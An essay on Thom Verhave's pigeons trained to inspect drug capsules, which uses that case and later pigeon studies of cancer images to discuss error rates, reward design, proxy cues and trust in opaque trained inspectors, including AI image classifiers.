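# Verhave's pill-inspecting pigeons and trust in trained inspectors that cannot explain themselves

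## How the pigeons were trained to inspect capsules

Around 1959 the psychologist Thom Verhave, who worked for a large pharmaceutical company, trained pigeons to pick out defective drug capsules. Each bird looked at capsules through a small window, pecked a key to classify them, and received food when it correctly picked out a defective one. The birds did well, but the company declined to put them on the production line, mainly because it feared bad publicity. Verhave described the work in "The Pigeon as a Quality-Control Inspector", published in *American Psychologist* in 1966.

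A pigeon is an opaque inspector, meaning a trained judge whose verdicts people can check but whose reasons they cannot see. Nobody can ask the bird which feature of a capsule made it peck. Many AI systems that sort images are also opaque inspectors, and people deciding whether to rely on them face a choice much like the one Verhave's employer faced.

### Verhave and the inspection problem

The details of the method here come from later descriptions, not the 1966 article itself. The main source is *Animal Guidance Systems* (1971), an Electronics World magazine piece that is mostly about animals that steer missiles and has a short passage on the capsules. The accuracy figures come from *Cotton in the Bottle*, an undated blog post by E. O. Smith that cites Verhave's article.

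Electronics World describes Verhave as a psychopharmacologist, a scientist who studies how drugs affect the mind and behavior. Smith calls him a student of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose training methods he used. Electronics World discusses Skinner at length but doesn't mention that Verhave was his student, so Verhave may not have studied under him. Neither account names the company or dates the experiment, and "around 1959" is approximate.

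The company made about 20 million gelatin capsules a day, and Electronics World calls sorting out the defective ones, known in the trade as "skags", an involved and costly process. At least some firms inspected capsules by hand at the time. An undated film in the Oddball Films catalogue shows women at another capsule maker, R. P. Scherer, running their bare hands over large trays of capsules to check them. Defects also seem to have been common by later standards. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Processing World, capsules of 1960s quality would jam modern high-speed filling machines every few minutes.

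### Operant conditioning, as far as the experiment needs it

Verhave used operant conditioning, which is training that changes how often an animal does something by controlling what follows the act. Skinner set out the basics in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an article in American Scientist. His apparatus was an aluminum box with a pigeon in one compartment. The partition in front of the bird had a round opening, and behind it sat a translucent plastic plate called the key. A peck on the key closed an electrical circuit, and if the experimenter had connected that circuit to the feeder, a tray of grain came within the bird's reach for a few seconds.

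Food used in this way is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the act before it more likely to happen again. Skinner reported that feeding a hungry pigeon just once, right after a peck, raised its rate of pecking. When he disconnected the feeder, the rate fell to its old level or below. The bird has to be hungry, so Electronics World describes a general routine for pigeons in which the trainer first keeps the bird on a minimal diet until it has lost 20 percent of its weight.

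To inspect capsules, a pigeon must also discriminate, that is, respond differently to different things it sees. A trainer teaches this by feeding the bird for pecking at one sight and withholding food when it pecks at another. Skinner's general rule was that a response becomes most likely when the animal sees or hears the same things it saw or heard when the food came, and less likely when any of them change. Norman Guttman and colleagues at Duke University measured how sharp the effect can be. They fed pigeons for pecking a key lit with greenish light of 550 nanometers, then stopped the food and projected other colors onto the key. The birds pecked considerably less at a color only 10 nanometers away. Skinner also mentions an experiment in which he and Charles Ferster brought nine different styles of pecking under the control of nine patterns on the key. So there was good reason, before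 anyone tried it, to expect that pigeons could learn to peck differently at dented or cracked capsules.

Pigeons also had practical advantages. *Pigeon in a Box*, a review of pigeons in laboratory research (Fernandez and Lattal, 2025), lists good vision, hardiness and a long life, often more than 20 years in captivity. It also quotes Ferster's observation that the pigeon comes with a ready-made response, the peck, which it can repeat at very high rates. Pigeons were still a fairly new choice when Verhave used them. Psychology journals seldom published pigeon research before the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* began in 1958, and rats were more common than pigeons in that journal for most of its first decade.

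### The belt, the window and the blackout

In Verhave's arrangement, a moving belt carried the capsules past the pigeon's box, and the pigeon saw each one through an inspection window. Smith states that the apparatus kept the pigeon, its key and its food dispenser apart from the belt, so no bird ever touched a capsule. Electronics World uses the term "window-key", which suggests that the window was itself the switch and that the bird pecked where it saw the capsule.

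The bird got food only when it made "an appropriate number of pecks" on the window-key. The magazine does not give the number. If it was more than one, a single stray peck would not have counted as a judgment. According to Smith, the peck also removed the defective pill from the belt.

The bird could make a mistake by passing a skag, which is a miss, or by rejecting a good capsule, which is a false alarm. After either mistake, it got no food and the inside of the box went dark for 30 seconds.

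Electronics World counts both kinds of error as "wrong pecks", which is a little odd for misses, because a bird can miss a skag by not pecking at all. The wording makes more sense if the bird also had to peck to pass a capsule as good, perhaps on a second key. This is a guess, since neither account describes a second key.

The 30-second blackout after each error was meant to discourage pigeons from rejecting every capsule. About 10 percent of the capsules on the belt were defective, or "skags." If food followed every correct rejection and wrong rejections had no penalty, a pigeon could earn every available meal by rejecting everything. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 capsules, 100 of them defective, a bird that rejected them all would make 900 false alarms and spend seven and a half hours in the dark. A bird that made ten errors would spend five minutes there. Skinner warned that punishing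 consequences have more complex effects than rewarding ones, so this arithmetic shows which behavior the rule favored but does not prove how a given bird responded.

### How well the birds did

Electronics World reports only that the results were excellent. The numbers in circulation come from Smith, who gives an error rate of less than 1 percent, a training time of one week, and errors that were "virtually zero" when two pigeons worked together. Smith cites Verhave's 1966 article for the error rate but gives no source for the other two claims, which may well come from the same article. Neither account gives the number of birds Verhave trained. Smith adds that such accuracy was unheard of among human inspectors, but gives no human error rate for comparison.

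There is little doubt that pigeons can do this kind of inspection. In a UC Davis news release on later pigeon work, Carole Gan quotes Edward Wasserman, who studies animal cognition at the University of Iowa, listing "misshapen pharmaceutical capsules" among the things that research has shown pigeons can tell apart. It is harder to say what "less than 1 percent" would have meant to the factory.

An overall error rate combines misses with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many skags get through. On a belt with 10 percent skags, an inspector that passed every capsule would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. A bird that was wrong on 1 percent of all capsules would let through one skag in ten if all its errors were misses. A drug company would want the two rates separately, but the retellings do not give them.

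As an illustration, suppose the bird misses 1 percent of skags and rejects 1 percent of good capsules. Among 1,000 capsules with 100 skags, it catches 99 skags, misses 1, and rejects 9 of the 900 good ones. It looks like a good inspector. Now suppose the capsules improve but the bird's error rates stay the same.

| Share of capsules that are defective | Skags caught per 1,000 capsules | Skags missed | Good capsules rejected | Share of rejects that are good |
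| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99 | 1 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 91% |

If 1 percent of capsules are defective and the bird misjudges 1 percent of both good and defective capsules, half of the capsules it rejects are good. If *d* is the share of defective capsules and *e* is the error rate of each kind, the share of rejects that are good is *e*(1 − *d*) divided by *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*d*, which is one half when *d* equals *e*. An inspector's error rate therefore has to be lower than the defect rate for most of its rejections to be right.

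Electronics World reports that 10 percent of the capsules on the belt were skags, but it is not clear whether the belt carried ordinary production or a mixture Verhave had prepared for training. If it was ordinary production, the factory made 2 million skags a day, and inspectors with the illustrative error rates would have passed 20,000 of them and discarded 180,000 good capsules. If Verhave had added skags so that the birds would see enough to learn from, the factory's defect rate was lower, and good capsules would have made up a larger share of the rejects on a working line.

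### Feeding the birds on a working line

During training, somebody had to know whether each capsule was good or a skag. The feeder had to operate after a peck at a skag and stay shut after a peck at a good capsule, and the blackout depended on the same information. The trainer's verdict on each capsule is called its label. A working production line has no labels, because a person who checked every capsule in order to feed the pigeon correctly would already have done the pigeon's job.

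Once the birds were fully trained, the company could perhaps have stopped rewarding correct pecks for a time. Skinner found that pigeons keep responding much longer without food if the food had come only now and then during training. One bird that had grown used to pecking 900 times for each feeding made 73,000 pecks in the first four and a half hours after the experimenters disconnected the feeder. But that count shows only that the bird kept pecking, and an inspector's pecks also have to be right. A bird learns to treat skags and good capsules differently because its responses to them have different consequences, and nothing maintains that difference once the consequences stop.

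One way around the problem is for staff to check a limited number of capsules in advance, some good and some defective, and mix them in with the unchecked ones. The machinery tracks the checked capsules. The bird receives food or a blackout only for its verdicts on these, while its verdicts on the rest are used just to sort the product. If one capsule in twenty is checked in advance, people do a twentieth of the old checking work. Skinner's results on occasional food suggest that a pigeon would keep pecking under these conditions.

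Seeding also makes it possible to count the bird's misses and false alarms separately while it works. This doesn't take many seeded capsules. If a pigeon catches 300 seeded skags in a row, that is fair evidence that its miss rate is below 1 percent, because a pigeon that missed 1 percent would do this only about one time in twenty.

The scheme's weak point is that the seeds have to look like everything else on the belt. If handling leaves them slightly duller, a pigeon can learn that only dull capsules lead to food or darkness, just as Skinner's birds pecked differently when the key turned from red to green. It might then judge the seeds carefully and the rest carelessly, and its score would stay high. Reusing the same few seeds carries a similar risk, given that Wasserman rates the pigeon's visual memory as highly as its ability to discriminate. The bird also learns to pass any defect that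 the checkers overlook when they label the seeds.

The 30-second blackout is a smaller practical problem, because each time the bird misjudges a seed, either the belt stops or capsules go by unseen in the dark.

### Paying two birds to agree

The other approach uses no labels. Two pigeons in separate boxes judge the same capsule, and both get food when their verdicts match. Skinner had already used agreement between birds during the Second World War, in his project to steer bombs with pigeons. In the prototype he demonstrated at MIT in 1944, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pigeon pilots*, three birds pecked at targets on screens, and two of the three had to agree on a course correction before the steering moved. On a capsule line, agreement would also determine whether the birds were fed, and this causes problems.

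A second bird can help because the two may rarely misjudge the same capsule. If each bird errs on 1 capsule in 100 and their errors are independent, so that one bird's mistake makes the other's no more likely, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the capsules, or 1 in 10,000. This would fit Smith's "virtually zero" for two pigeons, although Smith does not explain how the pair's verdicts were combined or whether their food depended on agreement.

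The multiplication leaves out the capsules on which the birds disagree, about 198 in every 10,000, and the factory needs a rule for them. If it rejects a capsule when either bird does, the pair misses only 1 skag in 10,000 but throws out nearly 2 percent of the good capsules, twice as many as one bird alone. If it rejects a capsule only when both birds do, it throws out almost no good capsules but misses nearly 2 percent of the skags. The factory keeps both kinds of error low only if a person or a third pigeon settles the disagreements. A person would still be saved most of the work, since only about 2 capsules in every 100 would need checking.

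The assumption most likely to fail is that the two birds' errors are independent. Two pigeons of the same species, with the same training, look at the same capsule under the same lamp, so neither can see a hairline crack on the side facing away from the window. Suppose each bird is wrong on 100 capsules in 10,000. If half of those capsules would fool any pigeon, both birds are wrong on about 50 in 10,000, instead of the 1 expected if their errors were independent. If each bird has error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*). For *e* = 0.01, even a weak correlation of *r* = 0.1 makes both birds wrong on about 11 capsules in 10,000. That is still far better than a single bird, but about eleven times the rate for independent errors. The factory could not pick out the extra errors, because its records look the same whether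 both birds are right or both are wrong.

Another problem is that the pigeons get food whenever they agree, whether or not they are correct. Two pigeons that both reject every capsule, or both pass every capsule, always agree, so a blackout for disagreement would not help. Well-trained birds have no immediate cause to start doing this. If one bird begins to make errors while the other stays accurate, the first loses food, which tends to correct it. The scheme therefore protects fairly well against errors by one bird, but it gives no protection when both birds change in the same direction. For instance, a new batch of gelatin might make good capsules look faintly cloudy, so that both birds start to reject them. Both would then get food for every shared false alarm, which would strengthen the mistake.

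A factory could also train new pigeons with no person involved, by placing each one beside a working pair and feeding it whenever it matched their joint verdict. The new pigeon would learn the pair's errors along with their skill.

Seeding the line with capsules that people have already checked requires some human work for as long as the line runs. Rewarding two birds for agreeing requires almost none, but only seeding makes the food depend on the actual condition of a capsule. The two methods could be combined by rewarding a pair of birds mostly for agreement and mixing in a few seeded capsules on which only the correct verdict earned food. The birds' verdicts on those capsules would show whether their shared standard still matched the company's.

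## Why the company refused, and how the story changed

The company turned the pigeons down, so it never had to choose between seeded capsules and paired birds. The two fullest accounts attribute the refusal to concern about what outsiders would think, though neither quotes anyone from the company. Nobody who tells the story blames the birds' accuracy.

### The decision

Smith writes in *Cotton in the Bottle* that management was delighted with the first prototype and middle managers were enthusiastic, but the owners refused because they feared a public relations disaster if competitors learned that pigeons did the firm's quality control. In Smith's account, Verhave replied that hawks would work just as well and asked what could be better than quality control with the eye of a hawk.

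The reply is both a joke and an argument. A hawk is no cleaner than a pigeon, so anyone who would accept hawks but not pigeons is objecting to the pigeon's reputation. But Smith reports no answer from the owners, who might well have refused hawks too, and gives no source for the exchange. It may come from Verhave's 1966 article, or someone may have embellished the story in a later retelling.

In 1971, Electronics World attributed the refusal to "fears of adverse publicity and similar interferences", but did not say what the interferences were. The writer added that the average layman imagines birds scratching with their feet in a pile of capsules, picking one up now and then, and fouling the pile. The writer introduced this picture with "it seems", so it may be a guess about the problem rather than something the owners said.

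Both accounts probably come from Verhave, directly or indirectly, and the company had refused his idea. This doesn't suggest that he made anything up, but an inventor is likely to remember a reason that makes the invention look good. Concern about publicity is also an easy reason to give an employee when turning down his project for several reasons.

The reported worry about hygiene is also weaker than it sounds. The apparatus kept the birds away from the belt, and the droppings and scratching feet in the 1971 account are only what a layman imagines. A drug company could reasonably have worried about the feather dust that pigeons shed, since a window does not keep dust out of a building, but neither account mentions this.

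The remaining reason is the firm's image with its customers and competitors. The owners could trust the birds and still predict that some customers would not, or that a rival's salesman would bring up the pigeons with every pharmacist he visited. That prediction could be right even if the customers were wrong about pigeons. The risk of losing business could also outweigh a real saving. If the birds saved the company 1 percent of its profits, a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of those profits would cancel the gain.

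### Skinner's pigeons and the committee

Skinner had already lost a similar argument during the war. He told the story in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), which he read at a meeting in Cincinnati in September 1959, around the time of the capsule experiment. *American Psychologist* published it six years before Verhave's article, so the journal's readers already knew a funny, rueful story about capable pigeons and the officials who rejected them.

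The wartime work, called Project Pigeon, began in 1940 with a harnessed bird that steered a hoist toward a bull's-eye by moving its head. Government scientists turned the project down twice, the second time partly because the United States had no steerable missile. In June 1943 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency for weapons research, gave the food company General Mills a modest contract to develop the system for a winged glide bomb called the Pelican.

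According to Skinner, a lens in the bomb's nose threw an image of the ground onto a translucent plate, and the pigeon pecked at the target. Each peck jarred open air valves at the plate's four edges. When the target was in the center, the valves let in equal amounts of air and the bomb flew straight. If the image moved as little as a quarter of an inch off center, more air came in on one side, and the difference in pressure sent a correction to the controls.

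The designers put three birds in the bomb's nose, each with its own lens and plate, so that a pause or stray peck by one would not matter. They later worked out a rule for when the bomb was falling toward two ships and the birds might choose different ones. The apparatus would punish a bird that disagreed with the other two until it joined them.

The birds did well in a simulator, but in January 1944 the agency refused to extend the contract. Skinner's group got one more hearing, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a specialist in the Pelican's controls argued that the group's data were inconsistent and that the device could not produce the signals they reported. Skinner thought he had traced the inconsistency to glancing pecks near the edge of the plate, which could be corrected. Another specialist exclaimed "This is better than radar!" after looking at graphs of the simulator's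 performance.

Two days later Skinner took a live pigeon to a committee of leading scientists. It had spent 35 hours in harness inside a black box, and each member was meant to watch it through a small tube. There was no time for that, so the committee asked him to take the top off. The pigeon kept pecking at the target even with light flooding the screen and the scientists peering in. When one of them blocked the projector beam, it stopped instantly. When the image came back, it resumed within a fraction of a second.

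Skinner wrote, "It was a perfect performance, but it had just the wrong effect." The sight of the bird reminded the committee how fantastic the proposal was, and he could see the members holding back their laughter. The official reason for the rejection was that the work would delay other projects with "more immediate promise of combat application".

An account from NIST, the US standards agency, which helped lead the wartime guidance research, supports Skinner. According to it, everyone agreed that the system worked but hesitated to put pigeons in control of bombs. The account borrows some of Skinner's phrases, so it isn't independent confirmation. His paper also contains a more ordinary explanation. The specialist who had found the inconsistency told the committee that it was still unresolved, and predicted that the signal would make the bomb swing about and lose its target. Skinner doesn't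 report any test in a falling bomb.

The Navy later gave the idea a much longer trial. Franklin Taylor, a psychologist at the Naval Research Laboratory, had it revived in 1948 under the name ORCON, for "organic control". *Project Orcon*, a web history of the program, reproduces a 1959 report from the trade magazine Electronic Design with some of the results. The pigeons pecked about four times a second, and more than 80 percent of pecks landed within a quarter of an inch of the target. But the bird kept the target on its screen for the whole flight in only 55.3 percent of simulated runs. The Navy gave up after three years of development and testing because the system had no more range than any other optical device and worked only in daylight.

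Skinner regarded the Navy research as vindication, and in one sense it was, because engineers had found that the birds could track a target surprisingly well. But although the Navy no longer treated the idea as a joke and had paid to study it, it still decided against using the pigeons.

### How the story changed in retelling

The capsule story has changed as people have retold it from memory. On a mailing list in June 1997, Sean Morgan recalled reading about an Australian pharmaceutical company whose pigeons hit a button when they saw a pill of the right color. Supposedly the ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity, had the company replace the pigeons with a human. Anders Sandberg, also on the list, suspected the story was a distorted version of Skinner's missile work. Brian Williams (1997), in *Re: Why not Planet of the Apes*, sided with Morgan. He remembered gelatin capsules and the word "skags"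 for the deformed ones, but he thought health concerns about the pigeons had stopped the project.

The detail that the company was Australian may have come from a magazine. *Project Orcon* notes that Electronics Australia reprinted the Electronics World article in January 1972, and a reader could easily have remembered the firm as Australian. This is an inference, since Morgan did not name his source. The ASPCA's role is harder to explain, because an American charity would be unlikely to give orders to an Australian firm.

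One version of the story has no refusal. A poster in *B.F. Skinner's pigeon-Guided Bomb*, a message-board thread, describes visiting a drug plant outside Philadelphia in the late 1960s and seeing a team of pigeons inspect pills. This is the only retelling by someone who claims to have been there, and another company could have tried the idea. But the poster also says that when a bird pecked, the machine rejected the pill and gave the bird a small reward. Rewarding every peck would soon have taught the pigeons to peck at every pill, so the poster either saw a demonstration with capsules that someone had already checked or has forgotten part of how the machine worked.

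The most elaborate version is a forum comment by someone recalling a psychology class taken more than 40 years earlier. In it, the drug company is a factory, and the capsules are parts that might lack paint or a cap. Three pigeons inspect each part. If at least two press their buttons, the machine rejects the part and rewards the birds that pressed. A fourth pigeon learns the job by earning food when it presses along with the majority. The factory decides against the birds because the public would never believe the research.

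The table compares these versions with the 1971 magazine account, the earliest of them. A detail missing from that account could come from Verhave's article, so it was not necessarily invented.

| Version | Shares with the 1971 account | Leaves out | Has that the 1971 account lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cotton in the Bottle* | Verhave, the drug company, the belt and window, fear of publicity | The word "skags", the blackout, the layman's picture | Two birds together, keen middle managers, competitors, the hawk reply |
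| Morgan, 1997 | A drug company, pigeons as sorters | Verhave, defects, results, fear of publicity | Australia, sorting by color, the ASPCA |
| Williams, 1997 | Gelatin capsules, "skags", pecking | Verhave, results, fear of publicity | Health concerns as the reason |
| Philadelphia poster | The belt, the glass, food for pecks, good results | Verhave, the refusal | Birds at work in a plant, human inspectors bored after an hour |
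| Forum comment | The belt, good results, worry about the public | Verhave, the drug company, the capsules | Painted parts, three voting birds, a fourth in training |

Only the pigeons inspecting products appear in every version. The reason for the refusal changes the most, and the moral changes with it. If health concerns ended the project, the company was being careful, but if the public would not have believed the results, the public was to blame. People have also given other reasons for the end of Skinner's bomb project. In a psychology textbook that Sandberg quoted, the military worries about a flock of pigeons with enough explosives to sink the American fleet. *Project Orcon* reports a correspondent's hint that administrators could not accept that the pigeons had to die. Skinner's paper gives neither reason.

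The three voting birds in the forum comment may also come from Skinner's bomb. The comment appeared under a video called *The WW2 experiment to make pigeon-guided missiles*, so the commenter had just had a reason to think about Skinner's birds. The two stories appear a few paragraphs apart in the 1971 article, and a lecturer could easily have told them close together too. But in Smith's account, two of Verhave's pigeons work together for food, so the capsule experiment may have involved some teamwork from the start. Skinner also enforced agreement differently, by punishing the bird in the minority, whereas in the forum comment the majority earns food. I think the teamwork most likely came from Verhave's experiment and the number three from Skinner's, though I would be wrong if Verhave's article describes three birds.

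### What a reasonable manager lacked

The surviving accounts of the capsule-inspecting pigeons describe a successful prototype but no trial on a production line, so nobody could have told the owners how the birds would perform after six months, during a molt, or when the gelatin changed color. People usually say the company refused because prejudice beat evidence, but that is right only if the evidence was good enough to act on.

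They also give no cost comparison, and using pigeons may have saved less than it seems. A pigeon that judged one capsule per second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so a daily output of 20 million would need about 700 birds, or 1,400 if two birds had to see every capsule. Electronics World estimated that a pigeon cost $1.50 or less, but each one also needed a box, a feeder, a window and a stretch of belt, as well as someone to weigh it and clean up after it. Human inspectors could look over a whole tray at a time, as the women at R. P. Scherer did.

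Feeding would also have been awkward at this scale. With 10 percent of capsules defective, a bird fed for every skag it caught would eat up to 2,880 times in a shift. At three seconds per feeding, that is almost two and a half hours of eating, and the pigeon would have stopped being hungry long before the end. The company would have had to reward only a small share of correct pecks, and then show that the birds stayed accurate.

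A manager might also have spent the money on the human inspectors. *A Behavioral Analysis of an Assembly Line Inspection Task*, a study of people doing this kind of work, found that spotting a defective item rewards the inspector for watching, and that the usual decline in attention depends on how watching is rewarded. If so, a factory could keep its inspectors more alert by changing how often they find defects, perhaps by adding known ones to the line.

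It was also unclear who would answer for a mistake. If a damaged capsule reached a patient, the pigeon could not explain to a customer or a court why it had accepted the capsule. A named person would have had to certify the birds, decide when to retire one, and take the blame. None of the accounts mentions anyone who had agreed to do this.

These gaps make the refusal defensible, but they don't show why the owners refused. The company could have filled most of the gaps cheaply by running a few pigeons beside its human inspectors for some months, comparing their verdicts, and shipping no pills that only a pigeon had approved. No account says the owners considered this. As far as anyone has reported, the drug company stopped at the prototype, while the Navy spent three years on its pigeons and learned their success rate and two specific limits.

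## What a trained inspector has learned: pigeons and cancer images

A trial on the production line might also have shown what the pigeons were looking at. The trainer fed a bird when its verdict matched the label, so the bird could earn food by using any visible feature that correlated with the label. Such a feature is a proxy if it accompanies the right answer in training but may not accompany it later.

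Suppose the trainer took the skags from a reject bin, where most had picked up dust, and the good capsules straight from the machine. In a run of 1,000 capsules with 100 skags, 95 of the skags are dusty and none of the good capsules are. A pigeon that pecks only at dust misses five skags and makes no other errors. Its error rate is 0.5 percent, which would fit the "less than 1 percent" that Smith gives for Verhave's birds. On a production line with no dust, the same pigeon would pass every skag. The trainer would get almost no warning from the feeding record, because a bird that pecks at dust gets nearly as much food as one that pecks at dents.

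Some faults aren't visible from the outside. If a capsule holds twice the right dose but the extra powder doesn't make the shell bulge, a pigeon can't detect the error, and neither could a trainer who labeled the capsules by eye.

Neither Electronics World nor *Cotton in the Bottle* mentions a bird that used a wrong cue, so the proxy problem is an extension of the capsule story and not a reported finding of Verhave's. A much later experiment gives more useful evidence of what pigeons learn from labeled images.

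### Sorting breast tissue

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to sort images of human breast tissue into benign and malignant (*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, 2015). Each bird pecked at an image on a touchscreen several times, and then a blue button and a yellow button appeared beside the image, one for each diagnosis. The bird got a food pellet for a correct choice. After a wrong choice, it saw the same image again until it chose correctly.

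Eight pigeons took part in the tissue experiment, four with full-color images and four with images the researchers had altered. The full-color birds viewed 48 images at each of three magnifications, half benign and half malignant, all from routine cases at one medical center. Each bird trained on 24 of the 48, and the researchers kept the other 24 for testing. They swapped the two sets between birds, so an unusually easy test set could not explain the results.

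In 15 days, the birds trained on full-color images went from 50 percent correct, which is guessing, to 85 percent. The researchers then rotated and flipped the images to make it harder to rely on remembering exact layouts. Accuracy on the new orientations was 77 percent on the first day, and accuracy across all the altered views was 83 percent by the fifth. The researchers then tested the birds on images they had never seen. A bird got food whichever button it pecked for a new image, so the test could not teach it the answers. On the first day, the birds got 87 percent of the familiar images right and 85 percent of the new ones. They did about equally well at the two higher magnifications once they had trained on those.

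The researchers already suspected that a bird might sort the images by darkness alone, because the cancer samples tended to be darker, with more contrast. For the other four pigeons, they removed the color, tinted every image the same purple, and adjusted brightness and contrast by hand until the two classes matched as closely as possible. These birds also reached 85 percent in training but got only 70 percent of new images right, so the shape or texture of the tissue was enough to beat guessing. Color and brightness probably accounted for a good part of the first group's accuracy on new images, although the two groups were different birds.

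Darkness may have been a useful cue, since tumors are often packed with cells, which take up stain. Levenson and colleagues mention that pathologists sometimes hold a slide against a white coat sleeve to see how blue it looks. But color also depends on how heavily a laboratory stains its slides. A bird that learned to rely on darkness with one laboratory's slides could mistake healthy tissue for cancer on darker slides from another.

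Image compression had a similar effect. When the researchers shrank the image files to 7 percent and then 4 percent of their original size, the second group's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 79 and then 73 percent, though the tissue in the pictures was the same. After 15 more days of training with feedback, the birds scored 92 and 90 percent on the compressed images.

The images that the birds kept getting wrong also suggest what they had learned. The hardest benign image showed healthy tissue so densely packed that it could be mistaken for a sheet of cancer cells. One of the hardest malignant images had few cells and a lot of pink connective tissue, which was more typical of the benign examples. The birds seem to have relied on features such as density, which usually, but not always, accompany cancer.

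### Four birds voting

The researchers also combined the verdicts of the four birds in the second group. An image's "flock score" was the number of birds that judged it malignant, from zero to four. They measured how well the scores separated malignant from benign images using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The individual birds scored 0.85, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73, and the flock scored 0.99.

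The paper's discussion reports this as a group accuracy of 99 percent, and Dunne repeats the figure in *Pigeons help prevent radiologists from missing malignancies on CT scans*. But 0.99 is not the share of images the flock got right, because someone would still have to decide how many votes make a positive diagnosis. The birds had also trained on all 48 images by then, so the result is weak evidence of how a flock would do with new ones. The individual scores are puzzling too. They are much lower than the roughly 95 percent correct that the paper says the same birds had reached on these images, and the paper does not explain the difference.

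### Memorizing the masses

Two further experiments used mammograms (breast X-rays). In one, four birds learned to detect tiny calcium deposits that can accompany cancer. In the other, four birds had to decide whether a visible mass was benign or malignant.

| Task | Training images per bird | Correct on familiar images | Correct on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue, full color | 24 at each magnification | 87% | 85% |
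| Tissue, single hue and matched brightness | 24 | 85% | 70% |
| Mammograms, calcium deposits | 20 | 83% | 69% |
| Mammograms, masses | 20 | 71% | 50% |

The figures for familiar images come from the first day of testing, except for the single-hue group, whose figure is the level the birds reached in training.

The four pigeons trained on the masses for 80 days. Two reached about 80 percent correct and the other two about 60 percent. On new images, the group was right half the time on the first day and 44 percent of the time over the next four days. Even the two best birds did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the pigeons had memorized the training images without learning what distinguishes a malignant mass. The paper cites evidence that pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images, so memorizing them was well within the birds' abilities.

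A panel of radiologists had scored about 80 percent on masses from the same collection. If the researchers had stopped after training, they could have reported that their two best pigeons matched the radiologists. Only the new images showed that the birds could not judge masses they had not seen before.

### What new images cannot rule out

A test on new images distinguishes memorization from generalization, the ability to respond correctly to items never seen in training. A bird that has only memorized the answers to 20 images has no answer for a twenty-first. But a proxy can help with new images as much as with old ones if both come from the same source.

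In the capsule example, the trainer could hold back half the skags for a final test. They would be just as dusty because they came from the same reject bin, so the dust-pecking bird would pass the test. More generally, suppose a proxy agrees with the label on a share *p* of the items the trainer collected and a share *q* of the items on the working line. A bird that uses only the proxy scores *p* both in training and on the held-back items, but *q* at work. With the dusty skags, *p* is 99.5 percent and *q* is 90 percent, and at work the bird is right only about good capsules.

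The tissue study has this limit too. Its training and test images came from one medical center, where a pathologist had picked relatively straightforward examples. Matching the images' brightness removed one suspected proxy, but researchers can only remove the cues they think of. A stronger test uses items from a different source, or changes the suspected cue and nothing else. For example, the trainer could wipe the dust off the skags and sprinkle dust on some good capsules.

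Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, ran a test of the second kind. They trained pigeons to classify ultrasound videos of the heart as normal or abnormal. A computer program had marked the left ventricle in each video with a red overlay that grew and shrank as the heart beat. The pigeons learned the task, but when the researchers removed the overlay, the birds could not reliably classify even the videos they already knew. Fading the overlay out gradually did not help. College students who had learned with the overlay could classify the videos without it.

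The red overlay was a reliable cue because it showed how much the heart contracted, and a healthy heart contracts more. Still, the birds had learned to read the overlay instead of the heart beneath it. Testing them on new videos that also had the overlay would not have revealed this.

Another recent experiment points the other way. According to Cancer Health, DiGirolamo and his team trained six pigeons on 12 videos of chest CT scans, half of them showing a lung nodule. The study appeared in *Animal Cognition* in 2026, and Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* quotes its abstract. The birds generalized to new scans, and also to emphysema and to hazy growths called ground-glass nodules, which look different from the nodules in training. This is hard to explain by memory or by a cue found only in solid nodules. The birds could still have relied on a cue common to all the scans of sick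 patients, for example if those scans had come from a different scanner.

### A proxy in a medical network

The same kind of cue can mislead programs that read medical images. Most of these programs are neural networks, which adjust a large set of internal numbers during training until their outputs match the labels. In one of the best-known cases, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from different hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both could therefore do well by identifying where an X-ray came from.

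The researchers trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was almost never wrong. They also calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, slightly higher than the best single pigeon's. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training images.

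These networks are now several generations old, so the results don't show how often current systems rely on such cues. The two checks still work for newer networks. Developers can test a network at a hospital that supplied none of its training images, and check whether anything that shouldn't matter, such as the hospital, can be identified from the images.

### The tank detector

People usually explain the proxy problem with a different story. In it, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network classifies every photograph correctly, even those the researchers had held back, but fails on a new batch from the Pentagon. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

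This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and none of them leads to an original report. In some versions the photos with tanks are the sunny ones, and in others the cue is the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. Chris Brew recalls hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

The likely source is a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford, whose group already used a processing step that removes overall brightness. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so the builders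 could not publish a reply.

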